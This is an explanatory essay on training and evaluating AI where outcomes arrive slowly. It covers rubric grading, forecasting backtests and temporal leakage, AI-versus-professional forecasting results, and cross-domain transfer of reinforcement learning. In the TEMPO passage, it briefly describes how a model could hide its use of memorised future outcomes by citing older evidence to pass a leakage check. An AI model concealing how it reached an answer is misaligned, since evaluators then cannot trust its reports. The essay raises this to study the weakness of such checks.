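Even a perfect judge with a complete rubric measures only whether an answer meets the standards of the experts who wrote the rubric, not whether the patient recovers. HealthBench can't measure recovery because its conversations are simulated. On this view, rubric training can bring a model up to the level of those experts but not beyond it.

A model can probably go somewhat further, partly because a rubric can combine the knowledge of many people. If 21 doctors each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 83% of the time. With 101 doctors, that rises to about 98%. Shen and colleagues' analysis of rubrics rests on the same principle, that many weak criteria can together produce a reliable verdict.

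People can also often recognise a better answer than they could write. Mathematicians confirmed that the DeepSeek proofs earned 118 points on a contest where no human entrant scored more than 90. Breaking a judgement into parts helps, because a doctor who would have missed a rare diagnosis may still be able to confirm each step that leads to it. HealthBench Professional fits this account, since the models outscored individual physicians on criteria that physicians wrote.

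The calculation about doctors' votes assumes that their mistakes are independent, but doctors learn from the same textbooks and trials. If the errors of any two doctors have a correlation of 0.2, a hundred doctors are only about as reliable as five independent ones, and their majority is right roughly 68% of the time. Adding more doctors hardly changes that figure. Breaking the judgement into steps doesn't remove a shared mistake either, because the experts would approve the faulty step. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Under a rubric from 1980, an answer that recommended antibiotics would have lost marks, although a bacterium causes many ulcers and antibiotics cure those cases.

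Judges also agree least on the parts of an answer where a model might outdo an expert. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models apply the same expert rubrics to long research reports. The two models disagreed on 28% of the criteria that required critical analysis, but only about 15% of those that required depth or a list of items.

A rubric carries some information about outcomes, because experts learned part of what they know from earlier patients. In the bicarbonate example, the advice to start with a partial dose reflects doctors' experience of correcting acidity too fast. If trials have already settled a question, a rubric can give a model feedback in seconds based on results that took years to collect. Otherwise, training on the rubric teaches the model to repeat current opinion more reliably, and somebody still has to treat patients and wait to find out whether that opinion is right.

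## Can past outcomes be replayed to avoid the wait?

Many slow questions have past versions whose outcomes are already known. Records show who won old elections, how share prices moved and which companies failed, so a developer can pick a date in the past, ask an AI system to predict what happened next, and grade the answer at once. Researchers call this backtesting and use it both to test systems and to train them.

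### Replaying one question

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) replayed questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. One was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026.

1. The researchers fixed a date, June 11, 2026, and gave the model the question as it stood then.
2. They hid everything later. The model's pretraining text had to end before that date, and a filter removed any newer search results.
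3. The model did its research and gave a probability of 20%.
4. The question had closed with the answer no, so the researchers could score the forecast immediately.

The usual measure is the Brier score:

(p − y)²

Here p is the probability given, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An answer of 20% scored 0.04, and it would have scored 0.64 if the meeting had taken place. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

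The formula rewards people for giving the probability they really believe. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who answers p can expect to score

0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

That is 0.30 for an answer of 0%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.21 for 30%. Nobody can average below 0.21 without information that changes the odds.

A single score is weak evidence of how good the reasoning behind it was. In the Iran example, the model searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign, which were almost two years out of date, and the filter rejected two pages the model tried to open. The model still scored better than a well-informed forecaster who had answered 40%.

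### Weather, where replay works

Weather forecasting shows how much a system can learn from the past under good conditions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has combined old measurements with a physical model to reconstruct the atmosphere hour by hour, back to 1940. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, trained on 39 years of this reconstruction. It predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, and it makes a ten-day forecast by feeding its own predictions back in 40 times. On later years outside its training data, it beat the centre's best single physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. The centre began running its own AI model in 2025.

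Each six-hour step gives GraphCast about 235 million numbers to predict, such as the temperature and wind at a million places and 37 heights, while the answer to a yes-or-no question about politics supplies at most one bit. The 39 years contain about 57,000 steps, and the old ones remain useful because the physics doesn't change, although the climate is warming. GraphCast also started with random weights and read no text, so it could not have learned about a storm in the test years from a news story.

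Even here, researchers have to watch for information from the future. The reconstruction for a given hour can draw on measurements taken up to nine hours later, so a careless choice of starting times would give the AI an unfair advantage.

### Training on resolved questions

Questions about politics, business and sport lack most of these advantages, but several groups have trained models on them. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date on which betting was open and gave a model with 14 billion weights the news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score.

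Ordinary GRPO, the method that scores each answer against others in its group, made the model overconfident. About 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 100%. The cause is that GRPO divides the score differences within each group by their spread, a step that was harmless when training on mathematics problems. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model answers 90% twice and 100% twice. If the event happens, the answers of 100% score better by 0.01. If it doesn't, they score worse by 0.19, so 90% is the better answer on average. Dividing by the spread makes the two gaps count equally. The answers of 100% then gain as much when the event happens as they lose when it doesn't, and it happens nine times in ten, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

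Without the division, only about 8% of forecasts were that extreme. However, some answers turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so Turtel and colleagues penalized this. Their most accurate model used a related method that subtracts a learned estimate of the expected score. They tested it on 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last outcome used in training.

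| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Model trained on the 10,000 questions | 0.199 |
| Model trained on about 100,000 extra machine-written questions as well, averaging seven forecasts | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. In a simulation, the trained model bet on every question and made $52 on bets costing $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market put at 40% to 60%. These figures may be unreliable, because even the untrained model made money against a far more accurate market. A misdated news story, or a price at which nobody could have traded, might produce the same result.

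When outcomes depend partly on chance, a model learns little from a small number of them. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, isolated this effect using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy replaced each answer with a weighted coin flip, so that an answer of 40 became 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise, and rewarded a small model for coming close to the flipped value. After 512 examples, the model got about 65% of the original problems right, no better than the roughly 67% it got when rewarded only for the correct format. Training on the true answers gave 75%. Levy thinks that training on flips would eventually work but would take far more examples.

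The same thing happened with real events when Levy trained models on final outcomes. The models settled on 50% for every question. Levy then used the current Polymarket price as the right answer for 512 heavily traded questions. Working from the same news summaries, a model with 1.5 billion weights ended up closer to the market's probabilities than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says the outcome experiments had used GRPO's division step, which weakens the comparison between outcomes and prices.

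Training on market prices removes the wait, because a price exists before the event does. But it rewards the model for agreeing with the market, just as training on a rubric rewards agreement with the rubric's writers. If the market puts an event at 70% and the best possible estimate is 50%, the model loses reward for answering 50%.

Afifi and colleagues returned to training on outcomes, but let the model do its own research during training. It could take up to ten steps to search the web, read pages and look up financial data before submitting a probability. They trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in one pass over 2,113 questions and tested it on 265 later ones. It scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about a twentieth of the running cost. Three other leading models did worse by 0.019 to 0.032.

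The lead over Opus is too small to mean much. If two models' scores on a question typically differ by 0.1, chance alone will move their average difference over 265 questions by about 0.006, three times the reported gap. All the models also scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, while the market scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those that the market put between 10% and 90%.

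The clearest gains were in behaviour. The model submitted a forecast on nearly every question, up from 79%, and its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often events happened, fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Better calibration is useful, but a model can achieve it just by making less confident forecasts, without learning anything new about politics.

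### Information from the future

A backtest measures forecasting only if no information from after the chosen date reaches the system. Researchers call such a failure temporal leakage, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) identifies many forms of it.

The choice of questions can reveal an answer. Suppose a visitor from 2035, who can already grade your answer, asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a no would not be certain until 2040. Backtests have this flaw when they include every question that has already been settled. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one published set of questions, and at least 10% of another, could be answered this way, without forecasting.

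Questions written afterwards from news reports are also suspect. One such question is whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that unless a body had turned up. On one set of questions written this way, even simple classifiers got more than 80% right.

Search engines also leak later information. A page may keep its old publication date after an update, or show today's headlines in a sidebar. Leaks through the ranking of results are harder to fix. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only results from before 2020, yet the top results were about American politics. The date became associated with politics only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021, but the search engine used that association to rank older pages.

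To prevent leaks, Afifi and colleagues blocked betting sites, removed text with later dates, and had another model check whether each remaining result revealed anything about the outcome. These filters can also remove legitimate evidence.

### Training on events teaches the events

Paleka and colleagues also describe a subtler problem that arises only in training. Each update can teach the model about forecasting, but it also teaches the model something about what happened. For example, the model might practise predicting who will win a presidential election and be rewarded for naming the real winner. If a later practice question is who will win the winning party's primary, the model can work out the answer from the earlier question and earn reward for remembering.

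Sorting the questions by date prevents this, and Turtel and colleagues did so. They also used each question only once, because the model learned the outcomes when it saw questions again. But sorting shortens the forecasts the model practises. When it reaches a question that closed in June, it has already trained on outcomes up to May, so it learns to forecast only a few weeks ahead, even if the question was asked a year earlier.

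Pretraining imposes a stricter limit. Practice questions have to close after the model's pretraining text ends, or the model may have memorised the answers. In December 2026, a model whose text ends in February 2026 has ten months of usable outcomes. To practise five-year forecasts, a developer would need a model trained on nothing from the past five years, and its skill might not carry over to a modern model. For language models, replay has so far mostly removed waits that were already fairly short. The questions that Afifi and colleagues used, for example, closed 7 to 90 days after the forecast date.

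GraphCast avoids this limit because its developers chose exactly what it trained on. A language model learns from much of the public internet, which contains the answers to most questions about the past.

### Measuring leakage and penalising it

Researchers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier ones, they suspect it has memorised the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied this kind of check to five leading models, using only questions that closed after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised an answer, but four failed the check. A model has more information about the months just before its cutoff, and that information goes out of date afterwards, so it does better on earlier questions even when it hasn't memorised the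 answers.

Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate staleness from leakage, however many questions a researcher collects. Comparing the model with an older one that could not have read any of the answers can separate them. Suppose a model's average Brier score worsens from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the older model's score goes from 0.18 to 0.21 on the same questions. Staleness and harder questions explain 0.03 of the change, so leakage explains the other 0.02, and the score without leakage on the earlier questions is about 0.17. This assumes that staleness affects both models equally. Researchers can also look for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff, since knowledge goes stale gradually but memorised answers stop at once.

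They also show that a faint memory is enough to distort a test. Suppose an event happened, and an honest forecast of 40% would have scored 0.36, where lower is better. If a vague recollection moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. The distortion is greatest for surprising events, where an honest forecaster would have done badly.

Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to leading models and found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged, though they could have missed small leaks. Many backtests may therefore be sounder than critics suspect, but only this kind of comparison can show whether they are.

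*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) instead trains a model not to use information from after a chosen date. The model must list its evidence with dates, and another program checks them. Accuracy counts only if no answer in a group uses later information. Otherwise, the whole group is scored only for leakage, and an answer gets 1 if it has no late claims, 0.61 if it has one, and 0.37 if it has two. If each answer has a 10% chance of leaking, a group of eight will have no leaks about 43% of the time, so the model spends much of its early training learning not to use later information.

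On stock rankings, athletes' salaries and court cases, this cut leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Accuracy rose by 6 to 13% on tasks where the legitimate evidence was informative. But the check covers only the evidence the model writes down. All the training cases came from before the models' cutoffs, so a model might remember that a company did well and then cite older, legitimate evidence for picking it. Once every answer in a group appeared free of leakage, the accuracy reward would favour answers that hid the use of memory in this way.

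### Backtesting investments

Investors have tested trading rules on old prices for decades, and they call the use of information that was not yet available look-ahead bias. Company accounts are a common source of this bias. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases now hold only the revised figures. A rule tested on them would avoid Enron's shares in 2000 because of figures that no investor could have known then. Testing only on companies that exist today causes a related error, because it leaves out the ones that went bankrupt.

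Language models add another problem, because their training data may include what happened. One of the *TEMPO* tasks is to rank five companies in one industry by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020. A model trained on text about the pandemic can use what that text said about which kinds of business suffered. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends moving through the data in order, always training on earlier periods and testing on later ones. It also recommends leaving a gap between the two so that commentary published after an event doesn't leak its result.

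Testing many rules creates false successes even when no information about the outcomes has leaked. If an investor tests 1,000 worthless rules at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will appear to work only because they happened to suit the past.

Fu also wants backtests to include trading costs and estimate how much money a strategy could handle. A simulated trader buys at the recorded price, but a real order for a million shares would have pushed the price up. We can't tell from the record how much, because nobody placed that order.

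### The options nobody took

The missing order is an example of a limit that would remain even if researchers removed every leak. A historical record contains what happened after the action someone took, but not what would have happened after the alternatives.

Weather forecasts can be tested on past records because a prediction doesn't change whether it rains. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the forecast, since the umbrella has no effect on the rain either. But a company choosing between a spring and an autumn launch needs to know how each would go, and its records will show only the launch it chose.

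Past records can also mislead because people choose different options for different cases. Surgeons tend to operate on patients who are strong enough to survive an operation. A model trained on hospital records could correctly predict that patients who have surgery live longer, but it would be a dangerous mistake to treat that prediction as a reason to operate on frail patients. More records would make the prediction more precise but would not prevent this mistake.

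The problem is solvable when people made past choices at random. Suppose a website offered one price to 90% of its visitors and a lower price to the other 10%, choosing by chance. To estimate what a new rule would have earned, an analyst multiplies each past result by

(chance that the new rule makes this choice) / (chance that the old rule made it)

and takes the average. If the new rule offers everyone the lower price, each sale at that price counts ten times and the rest count zero. Of 100,000 visitors, only 10,000 supply useful evidence, so the estimate is noisier. If the website never offered a third price, the formula divides by zero, and the old records can't supply an estimate without further assumptions. Governments and chief executives almost never choose at random, and many of their choices are unlike any made before.

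Forecasters have the same problem with conditional questions, such as whether inflation will exceed 3% if the central bank cuts interest rates in March. If the bank leaves rates alone, nobody learns the answer. A system trained on outcomes can still estimate the result of each option, but only the estimates for options that people took can be checked against what happened. Replay therefore works much better for predictions than for decisions, and the work that businesses would most like to automate includes many decisions.

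### AI forecasters against professionals

Live tournaments avoid leakage because the questions are about events that haven't happened yet. Since 2024 the forecasting website Metaculus has compared a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional human forecasters. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened / probability the professionals gave to it)

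A score of zero means the bots and the professionals were equally accurate. If the professionals gave a 50% probability to the outcome that occurred and the bots gave it 41%, the bots score about −20. The scores below are averages over each season's questions.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
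| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

Through mid-2025 the bots showed no sign of catching up with the professionals, partly because the professionals were also improving and partly because Metaculus had added harder types of question. In the second quarter of 2025, every professional beat every bot. By summer 2026, only four of the ten professionals beat every bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

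ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), has produced similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences between question sets. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

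The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots compete on about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that people took the top two places in the spring cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup on August 20, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. When the summer cup ended in September, AI systems took first and second place, the first time one had won. Luck can strongly affect rankings based on about fifty questions, so the cup is weaker evidence than the team comparisons.

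These results bear on a 2025 prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that most limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people working in teams with simple automated tools. They thought so much of the future was unpredictable that skilled people were already close to the best possible score.

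The prediction has held so far. The bots have matched a team of professionals but have not clearly passed it. This could be because they are nearing a ceiling, or because they are improving faster than the professionals and are just now overtaking them. Judging by the spread of the spring results, one season of about 100 questions would probably be enough to detect a true lead of 5 points. Detecting a true lead of 1 point would take about 2,600 questions, or most of a decade at three seasons a year, though a lead that small might not be meaningful anyway.

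A market price is harder to beat than a human team. In *The Copier Line* (2026), Dominus analysed 527 ForecastBench entries on questions taken from forecasting platforms and betting markets. Entrants were normally shown a market price from ten days before their forecasts were due. Even so, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for testing so many entries at once. On the benchmark's index, where higher is better, the typical results in August 2026 were as follows.

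| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Answers 50% every time | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, given the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did better than the price. Taken alone, each lead would pass an ordinary test (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus argues that this looser standard is fair for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis. But among the 90 entries not clearly worse than the price, chance alone would produce about two apparent winners. The test is equally strict for the superforecasters, so it doesn't show that people can forecast something that machines can't.

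### What produced the gains?

Most of the improvement in the tournaments probably came from better general models. Every season, Metaculus runs simple bots that use nearly the same instructions with different models. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot using OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96 bots. Over four seasons, the bot using GPT-4o fell from 4th place to 17th, then 44th, then 82nd as stronger models joined, though its instructions and news source also changed slightly.

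Research tools and the way a bot combines forecasts have since become more important. The spring 2026 tournament was the first in which none of these simple bots reached the top ten. Metaculus similarly concluded from a survey of bot makers after its autumn 2025 tournament that the surrounding software matters much more once everybody has a leading model. The choice of search service seems to matter less. In the spring, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model with different search setups, and their scores differed by no more than chance would explain.

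The makers of the strongest systems don't describe training on outcomes as their main ingredient. According to Metaculus, the winning spring bot runs several kinds of research in parallel, passes the results to general models and combines several forecasts. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, gathers recent news and has several models forecast. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Torchcast, which held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary table in July, does use models it trained itself, alongside commercial ones, but it has not published how it trained its models.

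Outcome training produced modest gains in experiments. Turtel and colleagues improved their model's Brier score by 0.025, including the benefit of averaging seven forecasts. Afifi and colleagues found that letting a leading model see the market price improved its score by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training they measured. They also cite a 2026 study that trained a larger open model on about 10,000 questions. Training raised the model's score by 7 points when it received research notes and by 3 points when it didn't, so training helped more when the model had good evidence.

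These figures come from small models and a few thousand to about 100,000 questions, so they don't show what a leading laboratory could achieve with far more. The laboratories could also be training their general models on resolved questions without saying so, in which case some of what looks like general improvement would come from replaying the past.

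## Do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to the rest?

Learned judges and replayed history are ways to give a slow field its own feedback. The field might not need this feedback if practice at mathematics and code improved a model's judgement in general. Researchers call it transfer when training on some tasks improves a model's performance on tasks it didn't train on.

Suppose a hospital asks a model whether to merge with a neighbouring hospital. The results of a merger take years to appear, and nobody can rerun it with a different decision. If practice on proofs and programs teaches a model to weigh evidence, catch its own mistakes and keep a long task organised, its advice on mergers should improve even though nobody has graded it on one. Slow feedback would then do little to limit what AI can do, though it might still delay people's use of it. If the practice improves only proofs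 and programs, somebody has to find feedback about mergers from judges or old records, with the difficulties those bring.

### The case for narrow gains

Ord, who calculated how little information RL extracts from long attempts, thinks this inefficiency leads to a lack of breadth. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he points out that pretraining covers thousands of subjects developers never had in mind, from Ming dynasty politics to Harry Potter fan fiction. A better score on a known test was therefore a sign of progress elsewhere, and the public kept finding abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that their makers hadn't noticed. RL's big successes, in olympiad mathematics and software engineering, came in subjects that laboratories had chosen to train on. Ord expects fewer unexpected abilities as RL takes a larger share of training.

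Older game-playing systems fit his hypothesis. DeepMind hoped that learning one Atari video game would help its program learn the next, but it usually made learning another game harder. DeepMind also had a program that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child. But these programs are a weak guide to language models. They had learned only their own game, so they had little to carry over, whereas a language model starts with rough knowledge of almost every subject.

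Some newer results still look similar. For *Gym-V* (2026), researchers trained models on one of four visual games and tested them on all four. Gains on the other games were mostly limited, and training on FrozenLake could lower a model's score on the number puzzle 2048. The researchers think a model can learn a default strategy that suits the training task but fails elsewhere. For instance, geometry questions may reward looking at the picture and answering at once, while other tasks need a step-by-step simulation. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that as RL went on, agents kept improving on the kind of task they practised but gradually got worse in unfamiliar environments.

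Karpathy accepts that skills may carry over to tasks that are hard to check, but he doesn't rely on it, calling it "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed". Developers can train a model directly on a chosen field, but they can only hope that skills learned elsewhere will generalise to it.

### The case for broad gains

Many useful habits apply across subjects. R1-Zero learned to review its own reasoning while practising problems with exact answers, and that habit should also help with a legal memo. Agents, models that use software tools to work through long tasks, also need to plan, read tool output and recover from errors.

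Several experiments in 2026 found that such habits carry over to other kinds of work. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), researchers trained a large open model from Alibaba on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and web research, none of them software engineering. The model got better at SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs to real programs. The researchers think it had learned to keep track of its goals and progress over a long task. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), general practice with tools raised scores on two separate agent tests by 7.8 and 9.8 points, while scores in mathematics, science and coding held steady or rose slightly. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that training on more than 100,000 coding tasks also improved other agent work, mathematics and general reasoning.

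In another study, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model trained on 1,700 expert-built tasks improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. Four of the six came out after the researchers had collected their training data. On the most ambitious benchmark, which consists of software projects that take many hours, the model's success rate rose from 1 in 20 to 5 in 20. If the two runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large almost one time in five.

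These experiments mostly show transfer between similar work, since office tasks and software repairs both involve long sequences of actions with tools. Negotiation shows more clearly how much similarity matters. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), practice at one price-haggling task raised a small model's score on another from 0.174 to 0.491, but practice in a calendar environment caused large drops in one of the haggling tasks and in job interviews.

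### What happens when a model trains on one subject

Commercial models can't show whether skills carry over, because their makers train them on many things at once. A controlled study trains each copy of one open model on a single subject, then tests it on all the subjects.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained copies of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Each copy trained on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (mostly working out what a program will output) and questions about tables. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose readily after training on other domains, but scores in logic, simulation and tables rose little unless the copy had trained on that domain. Even in mathematics and code, training on other domains helped much less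 on the hard tests than on the easy ones.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the difference, because models read far more mathematics, code and science than logic puzzles. Three models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics and science scored 1% or less on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house. A model of the same size that had been trained on these puzzles scored 39%. If pretraining does help skills transfer, training on other subjects might improve performance in medicine and law, because a great deal of pretraining text discusses them. Tasks that depend on a company's customers, rules and unwritten habits would gain much less, because almost none of that information is in the text.

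In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and found that some of its scores rose and others fell. The table gives the scores in percent.

| What the model practised | MATH500 | Two coding tests, average | Two puzzle tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.4 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Competition-style mathematics | 76.0 | 60.6 | 24.1 |
| Countdown, an arithmetic game | 67.2 | 29.6 | 21.1 |

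Some of the damage to coding probably came from changes in answer format. A version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions lost only about 2 points on the coding tests after practising Countdown. Similarly, code training lowered the raw model's MATH500 score from 56.4 to 50.8 but raised the instruction-following version's from 69.0 to 72.0. Li and colleagues found that code practice made the raw model's answers so rigid that the test software often couldn't extract them. Transfer studies can therefore mistake a change in how answers are presented for a gain or loss in ability.

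The training method also affects whether skills carry over. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, one with RL and the other to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions.

| Test | Before training | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
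| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

The copies trained by imitation and by RL did about equally well at mathematics, but imitation damaged other skills that RL preserved or improved. RL also changed the model's internal patterns and choice of words much less, which may be why it did so little harm. But the result doesn't hold for every model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that identical mathematics training changed the scores of Qwen3 and Google's Gemma-3 in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics.

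### From mathematics to open-ended requests

Nearly all of these tests have exact answers, so they measure transfer from one checkable subject to another. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the harder kind of transfer, to tasks without exact answers. They gave copies of Qwen3-4B the same amount of training, on 5,000 prompts each, and varied only the prompts and the reward. Some copies practised mathematics and were rewarded for correct final answers. Others practised ordinary chat requests, and a reward model scored their answers.

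The last two columns of the table show scores on tests made of open-ended requests. Each score is how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to another model's.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, exact check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
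| Half mathematics and half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Practice on mathematics with an exact check produced 45% of the gain that chat practice gave on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% of the gain on Arena-Hard. That is a lot of transfer, but it leveled off early. Another group had trained a model of the same size on 230,000 prompts with checkable answers from many subjects, and it scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the two benchmarks, almost the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Chat practice improved mathematics and coding about as much as mathematics practice did.

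The early stop suggests an explanation that favours the sceptics. A raw pretrained model often gives rambling or badly formed answers, and almost any training with rewards may teach it to answer the question. Once it has learned this, further training on mathematics would add little to its conversational ability. Yin and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Their open-ended scores also depend on a judge's preferences. The reward model may share those preferences, which would inflate the scores of the copies trained on chat. A second judge gave lower scores but ranked the models it compared in much the same order. No test measured whether anybody who followed the advice was better off. The models were also small and answered without long reasoning, the source of much recent progress. *R2-Write* (2026) reports that long reasoning helps with writing, but much less than with mathematics.

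### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

RL can pass on to other fields only what it has taught, and researchers disagree about whether it teaches anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Their measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

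pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − p)^*k*

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is about 92%. Training then raises its success rate to 50% on the first problem and lowers it to 0 on the second. Pass@1 rises to 25%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. Models trained with RL did better when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain the result, because when the researchers read the original model's answers to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. Learning from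 a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

Reliability matters more in an uncheckable field than this comparison suggests. If a model solves a problem only once in 256 attempts, a programmer with a test suite can still run all 256 and keep the one that passes. A doctor who can't tell which of 256 diagnoses is right has no use for such a model. RL improves the first answer, which is the one that counts when there is no checker.

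RL still has a ceiling because, as Rad and colleagues point out, it can't teach a solution that the model never produces. Later studies found ways past it, though most needed some help. Cheng and colleagues found that their trained models beat the original ones at zebra puzzles even when both had many attempts. On competition mathematics, the smaller trained model fell behind its original at 64 attempts, but the larger one stayed ahead throughout. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they gave it a stronger model's guidance on 20 of these problems, which supplied new ideas, and then returned to ordinary RL, which made the model use those ideas more reliably. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points across five models,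 while RL without the guidance changed it by −0.5.

A model might produce something new without a teacher by combining skills it already has. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so applying both to 41725 gives 17254 and then 47254. Three models learned each operation almost perfectly, yet none solved any of the 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. After the same RL training, two models still solved none, while the third solved 48% on the first attempt. The training logs show that the third model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before RL, and those few successes were enough to learn from.

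A little teaching beforehand had the same effect. After one of the failing models had seen 100 worked examples of combined operations, it solved 6% of the test problems, and RL then raised that to 45%. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result. RL extended a model's skill from short combinations to longer ones, but the model learned nothing if it had seen no combinations beforehand. Both results suggest that the dispute is partly about how rare a model's successes must be before RL for people to call the resulting ability new.

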